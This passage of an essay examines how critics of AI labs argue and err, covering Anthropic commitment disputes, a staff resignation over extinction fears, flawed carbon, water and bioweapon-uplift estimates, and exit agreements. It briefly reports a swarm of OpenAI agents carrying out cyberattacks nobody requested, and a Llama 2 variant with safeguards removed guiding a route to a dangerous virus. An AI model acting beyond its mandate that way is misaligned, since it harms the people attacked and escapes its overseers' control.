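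But the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. If all five resulted from a single decision to keep up with OpenAI, they may count for little more than one. It also assumes that Samin didn't pick the five worst-looking decisions out of hundreds. Even honest leaders who make that many will probably make five that look bad.

Mixing facts with inferences also lets the same suspicion count twice. A reader who already distrusts Anthropic will interpret Clark's false statement as a lie. If the reader then counts "Clark lied" as another reason to distrust Anthropic, the distrust is supporting itself. The false statement is evidence, but the reader's interpretation of it isn't additional evidence.

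Samin's request for specifics worked where readers could identify a source. He had attributed a quotation in the post to an Anthropic employee, and a reader pointed out that it was another forum user's memory of a private conversation. Samin checked, deleted it and apologised. He also reworded a passage about Amazon's influence after someone noticed that a remark he had quoted from Amodei, about holding firm against investors, seemed to be about Gulf states. Both errors were peripheral and took only a few lines to correct.

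Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to answer Remmelt Ellen's essay in detail, responded similarly to Samin. He strongly disagreed with the framing and implications and agreed with some of the underlying facts, but didn't say which ones. A numbered list of factual claims would have been easier for him to answer, or at least more awkward to leave unanswered.

One commenter who defended Anthropic went claim by claim through a sentence about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Samin had written that Anthropic lobbied hard to water the bill down, tried to kill it, and behaved better than other companies only because of internal pressure. The commenter rated these claims "complicated, false, and false", and thought Anthropic had wanted to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could. This breakdown shows what the two disagreed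 about, though not who was right. They could ask the legislators whether the original bill had any chance of passing.

### Taking one sentence apart

One of the six statements on Ngo's list was that Anthropic is "now basically just as focused on commercializing its products" as OpenAI. He pointed out that the two companies could differ greatly in how they divide their staff, computing power, executives' time and internal prestige. Most of these could be measured, at least in principle.

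Payroll records would show how many people work on products and how many on research. Someone would have to decide whether to count an engineer who builds safeguards for a paid product as product or research staff, and apply the same rule to both companies.

Usage logs would show where the computing power goes. Running models for paying customers is clearly commercial. Training a new model is harder to classify, because the company will sell it and its safety researchers will also study it.

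Calendars would show how executives spend their time, although a meeting about buying more chips could serve either purpose. Prestige is even harder to measure, but pay, promotions and an anonymous staff survey would give some idea of whose work the company values.

The word "now" adds another claim, that Anthropic has changed, so all of these figures would have to go back several years.

Even if somebody obtained the records, "just as focused" would still be an inference, because different measures might rank the companies differently. As an invented example, suppose that 40 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 80 per cent of its computing power serve commercial products, while OpenAI's figures are 60 and 70 per cent. A simple average gives 60 per cent for Anthropic and 65 for OpenAI, which is close enough to justify "basically". If computing power counts three times as much as staff, the result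 is 70 per cent for Anthropic and 67.5 for OpenAI, which makes Anthropic the more commercial company. The records would not show which weighting is right, and real figures could easily conflict in the same way.

The sentence also implies a judgement. Samin presents the commercial focus as a departure from Anthropic's original purpose, which he takes to be safety research on frontier models. Someone who thinks a safety-minded company gains influence by selling good products could accept every figure and see nothing wrong. To answer them, Samin would need an argument about what Anthropic owes the people who joined or funded it for other reasons.

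Outsiders have none of these records. They can count product launches, job adverts and research papers, and if a lab sells shares to the public they can read its accounts. The accounts would separate research spending from sales and marketing, but not safety research from research that makes the product better. A critic who had only this evidence could write:

> I can't see how Anthropic divides its staff or computing power. Judging by its product launches and fundraising, I think it is about as commercial as OpenAI. I also think a company founded to do safety research should be less commercial than that.

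The critic admits what they don't know in the first sentence, makes an inference in the second and makes a judgement in the third. An Anthropic employee could correct the inference without having to argue about the judgement.

This version is also three times as long and much less memorable. If Samin had treated every sentence this way, his post would have been very long, and busy people stop reading long critiques. Ngo admitted that his standard makes criticism more burdensome, and he didn't expect people to apply it to ordinary forum posts, only to accusations such as untrustworthiness. The easiest way to meet the standard is to make fewer accusations. Samin could have dropped the comparison with OpenAI without weakening his case, since he had better evidence for other claims.

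### Words that describe and judge at once

Sometimes a critic can't put the fact in one sentence and the judgement in another, because a single word expresses both. "Reckless", for example, means roughly that someone knowingly took a large risk without good enough reason, so it both describes and condemns what they did, whereas "late" only describes and "wrong" only condemns. Philosophers call ideas like recklessness thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams made popular.

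Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the description in a thick concept from the judgement. Simon Blackburn thought we can consider what a word like "cruel" describes separately from the attitude it expresses. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that someone who didn't share the concerns behind the word might be unable to predict which new cases people would apply it to. If McDowell is right, there may be no neutral description that picks out exactly the reckless acts, and people who disagree about what matters will also disagree about which acts are reckless.

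The word "lie" is easier to separate into fact and judgement. Clark had said that the New York bill could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Samin called this a lie, while a defender of the bill called it misleading. Samin could have made his point by calling the statement false, which anyone can check against the bill's $100 million threshold. To show that it was a lie, he would also have to show that Clark knew it was false and wanted people to believe it anyway. Samin wrote that Clark would have known, which is plausible for someone who works on AI policy but is still an inference about his thinking.

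"Commitment" is much harder to split into fact and judgement. An example is the dispute over whether Amodei promised Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern dated his conversation to late October 2022. As he remembered it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first. Samin said that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, an early Anthropic investor, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common tests.

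People disagree about what Amodei had said before the release, though hardly anyone disputes the release itself. Ray Arnold, another LessWrong user, recalled Anthropic employees telling him that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the strategy for a while. Arnold said that Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what they heard, or that Amodei might have communicated badly, changed his mind, been vague on purpose, deceived himself or lied. Samin himself said it was unclear whether Gwern had understood the policy as a promise.

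A recording of the conversations would settle which words Amodei used, but listeners might still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a commitment, because people disagree about what creates one. On a strict view, someone has to say that they are binding themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a person can take on an obligation by deliberately leading somebody to count on them, even without using the word "promise". On his view, it would matter whether Amodei meant Moskovitz to rely on what he said.

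Arnold thought it didn't matter much which explanation was right, because if a chief executive who is raising huge sums for a dangerous technology misleads a major investor, even by accident, people should be more sceptical of his other reassurances. Another commenter agreed that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour, but thought it was probably good that the company had pushed the frontier. "Anthropic broke its commitment not to race" combines the complaint about honesty, which this commenter accepted, with the complaint about racing, which they rejected. Combining them makes it easy for readers to accept or reject both together.

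A critic can use the word "commitment", but should first say who heard what, when, and what the company did later. Readers who object to the word will then still have the facts. Samin also wrote that Anthropic should say so if its policy had changed and, if it hadn't, explain how its releases were consistent with it. Anthropic could do either without admitting that it had broken a promise, which makes the request easier to act on than the accusation.

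### When the company's own staff agree

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, made some of the accusations that critics like Samin had been making, and his colleagues confirmed several of the facts. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and explained why on X. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

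Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives. These are judgements, and both "responsibly" and "gambling" are thick terms, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. He also made a factual claim about what other people think. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

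Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

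They confirmed less than it might seem. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, which hardly supports the charge that it is acting irresponsibly. And both men confirmed that people at the labs hold a belief, not that the belief is true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made this distinction well in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that some of Coxon's claims were true, some were speculative and some were outside Coxon's expertise. He thought Coxon could testify to what people at the two labs were thinking, but he dismissed the idea that humanity would be gone by 2030.

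Some of Coxon's opponents criticized his career instead. Marcus complained that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. His short time there might have mattered if readers had only his word for what his colleagues believed, but it mattered much less once those colleagues had spoken for themselves. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). That removes one possible motive for exaggerating or for promoting the company, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

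Then the chief executive largely agreed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published a few days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) called it "reckless" to build AI too fast and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

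Coxon and Amodei described the danger in similar words but wanted different things done about it. Coxon wrote that solving the problem might require something like a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei later wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

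Paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the danger but about who gets to be in control. That is partly right, but Coxon and Amodei agreed on only some of the relevant facts. Amodei also believes that if careful companies don't build AI, people will either lose its benefits or see authoritarian governments take the lead, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. These are predictions, and someone who rejected them could oppose his plan while sharing all his values. To show that the two men differed only in values, Paddo would need to show that they agreed on what would happen if Anthropic stopped, as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

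Even the word "gambling" includes a factual assumption. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If so, asking whether the gamble is worth taking leaves out most of what a company can do. But a critic can accept this and still think that Anthropic is running far too large a risk, since being able to reduce a risk does not remove it.

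Other disagreements are about authority. The technology critic Dave Karpf fully agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race. More evidence about the models wouldn't answer that objection, because it is about who has the right to decide.

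It is hard to say whether Coxon changed anything at Anthropic. Amodei's first essay came out very soon after Coxon resigned, but he might well have written it anyway. He attributed his change of mind to events over the previous few months, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

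Coxon also had advantages that outside critics lack. He was an employee until the day he posted, so his colleagues had less reason to suspect him of wanting to hurt the group, and he could report what executives said in private. If Samin had written the same thing, it would have been one more claim from unnamed sources. But Hubinger and Marks have now put their views on the record, so outside critics can quote them when saying that senior safety staff at Anthropic fear human extinction.

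## What happened when a critic's central figure or citation was wrong?

Two of the best-documented mistakes by critics of AI companies concern carbon emissions and water, not the dangers of the models. They are useful because anyone can calculate their size, which is rarely possible when a critic accuses a lab of skipping a safety test. A third dispute, over biological weapons, is closer to the usual subject of safety critiques, but nobody can quantify the mistake. All three are case histories, so they can't show how anyone would have reacted if the critics had been right.

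### Five cars' worth of carbon

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated how much energy it takes to train language models. Their highest figure was for a neural architecture search that Google had run to find a model design called the Evolved Transformer. In this kind of search, a computer tries out thousands of designs to find a better one. The researchers estimated that Google's search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes.

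Google had published the number of training steps in the search, 979 million, but not the energy it used. So the researchers assumed that each step took as long as a step in training a full-sized model called Transformer (big), which needs 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips for 300,000 steps. At that rate, the search would have taken 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the power the machine drew (1.515 kilowatts), by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide that an average American kilowatt-hour produces:

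274,120 × 1.515 × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 626,000 pounds.

One of the researchers tweeted a table containing the figure, and news outlets picked it up. According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Emma Strubell co-wrote, many people then took it for the emissions from training any AI model. The original paper had put emissions from the ordinary training of Transformer (big) at only 192 pounds. At the time, the researchers thought their figures might be too low. They told MIT Technology Review (2019) that the figures should be treated as baselines, because developing a new model usually takes many training runs.

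Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) also cited the 284 tonnes in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in a section on the environmental impact of large language models. They added a small mistake by writing that Strubell's team had trained the model, when the team had only estimated the emissions from a search that Google ran.

Google had objected to a draft of this paper in late 2020, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, lost her job in the dispute. She said Google had forced her out, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said she had threatened to resign unless the company met certain conditions. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Dean told colleagues that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. The magazine's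 copy of the draft cited 128 works and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper, but argued that they weren't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

Four of the six coauthors worked at Google, so this wasn't purely an outside critique. The 284-tonne figure was also a minor part of it, since environmental impact was only one of four main risks the paper covered. On energy, Dean publicly complained that the draft left out findings on how to make models more efficient (Information Age, *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*), not that the figure was wrong.

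*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2021) put the search's real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate from nearly two years earlier. Most of the team, which included Dean and the inventors of the Evolved Transformer, worked at Google, so they could look up which chips had run the search and how much power the chips had drawn.

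| Correction | Effect | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2019 figure) | – | 284 tonnes |
| The search tried out designs on a smaller model | 2.3 times less | 122 tonnes |
| It processed an eighth as much text per step, so it needed one chip, not eight | 8 times less | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's own chips did the work with less energy than P100s | 3.3 times less | 4.6 tonnes |
| Google's data centre had lower overheads (1.10, not 1.58) | 1.4 times less | 3.2 tonnes |

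The search ran in Georgia, where electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so the location made almost no difference. The correction also contains an error. One appendix gives 117,780 chip-hours where the team's figures multiply to 117,480, but this doesn't affect the result.

Strubell's team could hardly have avoided the errors in the last two rows, which made the estimate about five times too high, because Google hadn't published how much power its chips used. The team left the emissions for those chips blank for that reason. But the errors about the size of the search, which made the estimate nearly 19 times too high, came from misreading a public paper. The inventors of the Evolved Transformer had described their smaller trial runs there, though they later agreed that the details were scattered and hard to piece together. The team's own 2019 figures also contained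 a clue to the mistake. They had estimated that the search would cost no more than $147,000 on Google's chips and at least $943,000 on P100s, partly because the first price assumed the small model and the second assumed the big one.

Other researchers then made the error much worse by treating the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one Evolved Transformer, when it was meant to estimate the one-off emissions from discovering the design. Training a medium-sized one emits about 2.4 kilograms, so they were wrong by a factor of about 120,000, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*.

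The same paper called the original estimate "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". In a Twitter thread, Strubell accused Dean of bringing up the error at every opportunity, and accused him and David Patterson of using their seniority against a junior researcher to protect their own or Google's reputation. Strubell had joined Google part-time in 2020 and said that dealings with the two men had contributed to the decision to leave. This is only Strubell's account, and Strubell chose not to give the details in public.

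Strubell accepted that Google's figures were "technically more correct" but said this was mainly because Google had proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. This explanation is too generous to the original estimate, because carbon intensity hardly mattered and the larger mistake was about a published method. Bender (2024), in *On the energy demands of "AI"*, argued more convincingly that the recalculation strengthened the case for transparency. If Google had reported the energy its search used, nobody would have needed to estimate it.

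The dispute led Google to publish more. Patterson and colleagues gave the energy use and emissions of four large Google models and OpenAI's GPT-3, and credited Strubell with suggesting that they include these five. They also reported that some colleagues who read early drafts had moved the training of a large language model to a cleaner data centre. In their 2022 paper, they reported that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of Google's energy use, based on one week in April in each of three years. They said no other giant cloud company had published such a figure.

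This openness didn't last. Luccioni and colleagues found that 10 per cent of notable AI models released in 2022 came with direct information about their energy use or emissions, but that the share then fell sharply. In 2025 Wan and colleagues listed Google among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, although Google had reported emissions for its open Gemma models. Smaller developers are no better. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had any reported environmental footprint.

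Concern about training emissions continued after the "five cars" estimate was debunked. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the figure they had just debunked. Google later reported 1,248 tonnes for Gemma, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the old figure. When Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, 9 per cent still said that training a language model emits as much as five cars, which is now far too low for the largest models.

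### A town's water in Chile

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described a community in Cerrillos, Chile, that had spent years resisting a proposed Google data centre. She wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

Google had told the Chilean government that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by the residents' use in 2019, which a government document gave as 5,097,946 litres, and got 1,045. The document had the wrong unit. The figure was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

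Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., found the mistake by dividing the official figure by the population. The result was less than 0.2 litres per resident per day, which isn't enough to drink. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, he also pointed to local records in cubic metres that matched, and guessed that Hao had mixed up the units.

Hao replied in the comments that the figure had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it meant cubic metres, but the agency never answered. Hao and her collaborator printed the number after Chilean journalists and organisations they spoke to backed it. Hao had therefore suspected the actual error, and could have confirmed it by doing the same division as Masley.

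Her first reply promised to ask the agency again but didn't admit a mistake, and some readers thought this was evasive. One commenter on Masley's blog had wanted to buy the book for its account of OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman but now refused to, and considered the failure to admit the error worse than the error itself. Another reader thought she had responded well by explaining how the number got into the book.

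Hao acknowledged a substantial error on Twitter in November, as Undark (2025) reported. On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction and took full responsibility. In the corrected sentence, she writes that the data centre could use more water than the population of Cerrillos. She also fixed a second problem that Masley had raised. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but this was the amount that data centres and power plants would withdraw, and they would return about 90 per cent of it to the source. Masley commended her for the changes.

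Masley and Hao still disagree about whether to discount the figure of 169 litres a second, the most the data centre would be allowed to draw. Masley pointed to a Google site in Oregon with the same limit that used only about a fifth of it. Hao answered that there is no agreed discount for a building that doesn't exist yet, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it requested 48 per cent more water for three data centres. Masley's claim that the book was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines the unit error with his own discount, so only the factor of 1,000 from the unit error is undisputed. His post also converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year instead of 1.39 billion, but his conclusion that the site would use about 3 per cent of the regional water supply still roughly holds.

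The error was central to Hao's comparison but not to the residents' complaint. By her account, local activists had found the 169 litres in Google's 347-page filing in 2019 and objected to that. One of Masley's readers argued that the corrected figure is more worrying, because a water source that has to supply twice as many people as before may run short, while one that can supply a thousand towns could easily supply one more. But the wider system serves about 650,000 people, and if Masley's 3 per cent is right, the data centre would be a modest extra burden on it.

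People have since exaggerated the mistake. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment advertised a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) as explaining why Hao's bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". Hao had reported Google's figure correctly but understated the water use of one Chilean municipality. Her separate estimate for AI worldwide was about ten times too high, if one counts only water that is used up.

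### Biological weapons and a missing comparison

Anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights have been published and strip out its safeguards. In 2023 researchers warned that this could help people without much expertise make biological weapons, and a policy paper cited such warnings to argue against openly releasing powerful models. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) looked up every citation about biological risk in the policy paper and concluded that none was good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The others all went back to a single experiment without a control group.

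A control group matters here because a lot of information about pathogens is already public. Suppose six out of ten people with a chatbot find instructions they shouldn't have. If six out of ten people with only a search engine would find them too, the chatbot has added nothing, but an experiment that tests only the first group can't show this.

Another 2023 paper had the same weakness. Its researchers used a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that no longer refused dangerous requests. They reported that it could guide someone along the easiest route to a dangerous virus in 30 minutes, provided the person could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. Critics objected that anyone who could spot the wrong answers might not need the model. In an online discussion, the researchers conceded that their paper couldn't show that current open models made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly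 more likely, because it included no comparison with Google searches. They stood by their main point, which was about more capable future models.

The missing control group therefore seriously weakened any claim about the models of 2023. It weakened the claim about future models less, but an experiment that can't show how much a weak model helps is also a poor way to predict how much a strong one will.

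1a3orn had shown that the citations didn't support the claim, but not that the claim was false. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that nobody had done the necessary controlled experiments, but thought the essay exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk. The word "propaganda" also invited an argument about motives. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* thought 1a3orn's most important charge was that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had either supervised its grants badly or knowingly paid for propaganda.

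Later studies did include the comparison. The research organisation RAND found that chatbots had no effect on the viability of plans for a biological attack. But those chatbots still had their safeguards, so the result may not apply to open models without them. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

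The trial supports 1a3orn's doubts about the models of 2023, which were much weaker than the ones Hong's team tested. It is less informative about the much stronger models of late 2026. Finding "no significant difference" also does not rule out a modest effect, and even that could matter if the possible outcome is a pandemic.

People who worried about open models mostly still do, but they now worry about future systems. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mainly through a small chance of a pandemic. This is a rough guess, as its author admits, and it applies only once models reach that level. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicted that AI agents would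 soon operate specialised biological software for people and explain the results in plain language. A trial of last year's chatbots can't confirm or refute that prediction.

### Why some errors lasted longer

| | Carbon | Water | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 88 times too high | 1,000 times too high | Unknown |
| Central to | The "five cars" figure, but not the call for disclosure | The comparison with residents, but not their objection | Claims about the models of 2023 |
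| Correction | After 22 months, by Google | About a month after Masley's post, by Hao | Partial concession by one team; controlled studies came later |
| Wider concern | Survived, and later models emitted more | Survived in a much weaker form | Survived as a concern about stronger models |

Hao's error, the largest of known size, took the least time to correct once someone had pointed it out. Masley needed only the population of Cerrillos to show that her figure was impossible. Strubell's figure was plausible, and only Google knew how much power its chips had used. In the biological case, nobody had yet run the experiment that would have supplied the missing information, so neither critics nor defenders of open models could prove much.

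But an error that is easy to check can still go unnoticed. *Empire of AI* had almost 1,000 Amazon reviews when Masley wrote his post, and he believed he was the first to spot the problem. Corrections also spread more slowly than the original claim. By 2023 about 1,500 papers had cited the 2019 carbon estimate, according to Patterson (2023), and journalists were still repeating it two years later.

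The carbon dispute is the only case with a clear record of a company acting on a critic's suggestion, even though the critic's best-known number was 88 times too high. Google had a good reason to engage with the estimate, because the true figure made the company look much better. It announced the recalculation in a blog post titled *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. Google would have had far less reason to publish the same data if Strubell's estimate had been 88 times too low.

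## Which criticisms of company conduct changed it, and which did not?

Google could settle the argument about carbon by looking up how much power its chips had used. A lab accused of silencing its staff or breaking a promise also has the relevant records, but it has less reason to open them. Five accusations of this kind, made between 2024 and 2026, had very different results. The evidence comes from press reports, company documents and forum arguments, so it shows what each company did more clearly than why.

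### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests after a set period. Employees assume that nobody can take it back after that. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity. Piper had seen the agreement, and a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said publicly that he gave up his equity to leave without signing.

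OpenAI didn't comment before publication. Afterwards a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't cancel it if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only, "This statement reflects reality." The statement also didn't address the main accusation, that OpenAI threatened to take people's equity, because a company can make that threat for years without carrying it out.

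A day later the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it.

On 22 May Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, required people to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In emails, OpenAI gave two departing employees seven days to sign and pushed back when they asked for more time. When another employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he wouldn't be able to sell it. Vox also had the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. They allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and Altman had signed them in April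 2023.

Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know about the threats. Vox wrote, more cautiously, that they complicated his claim that he didn't. Altman signed the papers but may not have read every clause. Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before Vox did.

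The company then conceded much more. According to CNBC (2024), it wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering only a majority of past employees.

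Vox had also asked OpenAI to commit to not stopping anyone from selling their equity because they had refused to sign or had criticised the company. About a month later, OpenAI agreed to let current and former employees take part equally in its yearly share sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also dropped a rule that had excluded people who now worked for competitors. Current staff kept priority only when there were too many sellers. This is good evidence that OpenAI acted on the criticism, because the change came quickly and closely matched a specific request. But Vox was not the only source of pressure, since CNBC had reported on the sale rules earlier in June and shareholders had complained about them.

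Nobody seems to have found a central error in Piper's reporting. The most doubtful detail is whether Kokotajlo lost his equity, because OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's. If that is true, he wrongly believed he had given up a fortune when he left. That would be a peripheral error, caused by the threat to cancel equity. Piper also claimed that OpenAI's leaders had probably never wanted much input from the world. OpenAI dealt with the contracts but did not respond to this claim about its leaders' motives.

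It is harder to tell how many people OpenAI released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 former employees may have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being free. Most people who get a letter like this have no reason to announce it, so the low number is weak evidence about the rest.

### Anthropic's severance terms

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He based this on private information he couldn't share. He added that he didn't know of Anthropic withholding anyone's vested equity, so he was accusing the company of less than OpenAI had done.

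Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed most of this in the same discussion. He said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June, and it wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He asked critics to keep pressing Anthropic and other developers.

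In this case the company got a fact wrong, not the critic. McCandlish said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but Habryka replied that the ones he had seen plainly forbade it. Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed agreement in return for a cash payment when he left Anthropic in 2022, and he told McCandlish its terms were explicit. Anthropic then said it was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk about confidential agreements, not that it had never offered them. Nanda asked to be released from his agreement, and the company agreed.

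Anthropic says it began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, and before Habryka's post. Criticism of OpenAI may therefore have done more to change Anthropic's contracts than criticism of Anthropic did. Habryka's post made the practice public and led to Nanda's release. One commenter complained that Anthropic should have volunteered the information as soon as the OpenAI story broke.

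Other commenters pointed out that start-ups often include both kinds of clause in severance agreements, and that employees who refused to sign one at Anthropic also had less to lose, because they would forgo a payment they hadn't yet earned. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now allows non-disparagement clauses only if they don't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

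### Early access for the British institute

In November 2023 the British government set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. It announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that leading AI companies had agreed "to partner with the institute". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, went further, telling a parliamentary committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement" on testing models before their release.

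In April 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the institute the planned access to their next models before release. Anthropic hadn't yet done so either, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

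Many people on social media repeated the story as proof that OpenAI and Anthropic had broken a commitment. A LessWrong user looked for the commitment and couldn't find it. The news reports this user found described a plan that companies and countries had agreed to, but none linked to it. The document the user eventually identified didn't seem to contain a promise by any named company to submit its future models for testing.

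The missing promise is a central error in a complaint that labs had "broken their word", but not in a complaint that the institute couldn't test important models before their public release. Nothing in this dispute showed the second complaint to be false. In February, Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported the institute's statement that it had started pre-deployment testing, but that doesn't disprove the complaint either, because the institute could have been testing some other company's models.

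The people who repeated the accusation had a decent excuse, because a cabinet minister had told Parliament that there was an agreement. But a minister who has just hosted an international summit has an obvious reason to make its results sound firmer than they were, and few of the people who shared the story seem to have checked it.

Anthropic's relationship with the institute has changed a lot since then. In April 2026 it gave the institute access to Mythos, a model it had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that no other government body outside the United States got access for safety testing. No public evidence links this access to the Politico story two years earlier, and by 2026 Anthropic had its own reasons to want expert testers.

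### The shrinking promises in Anthropic's policy

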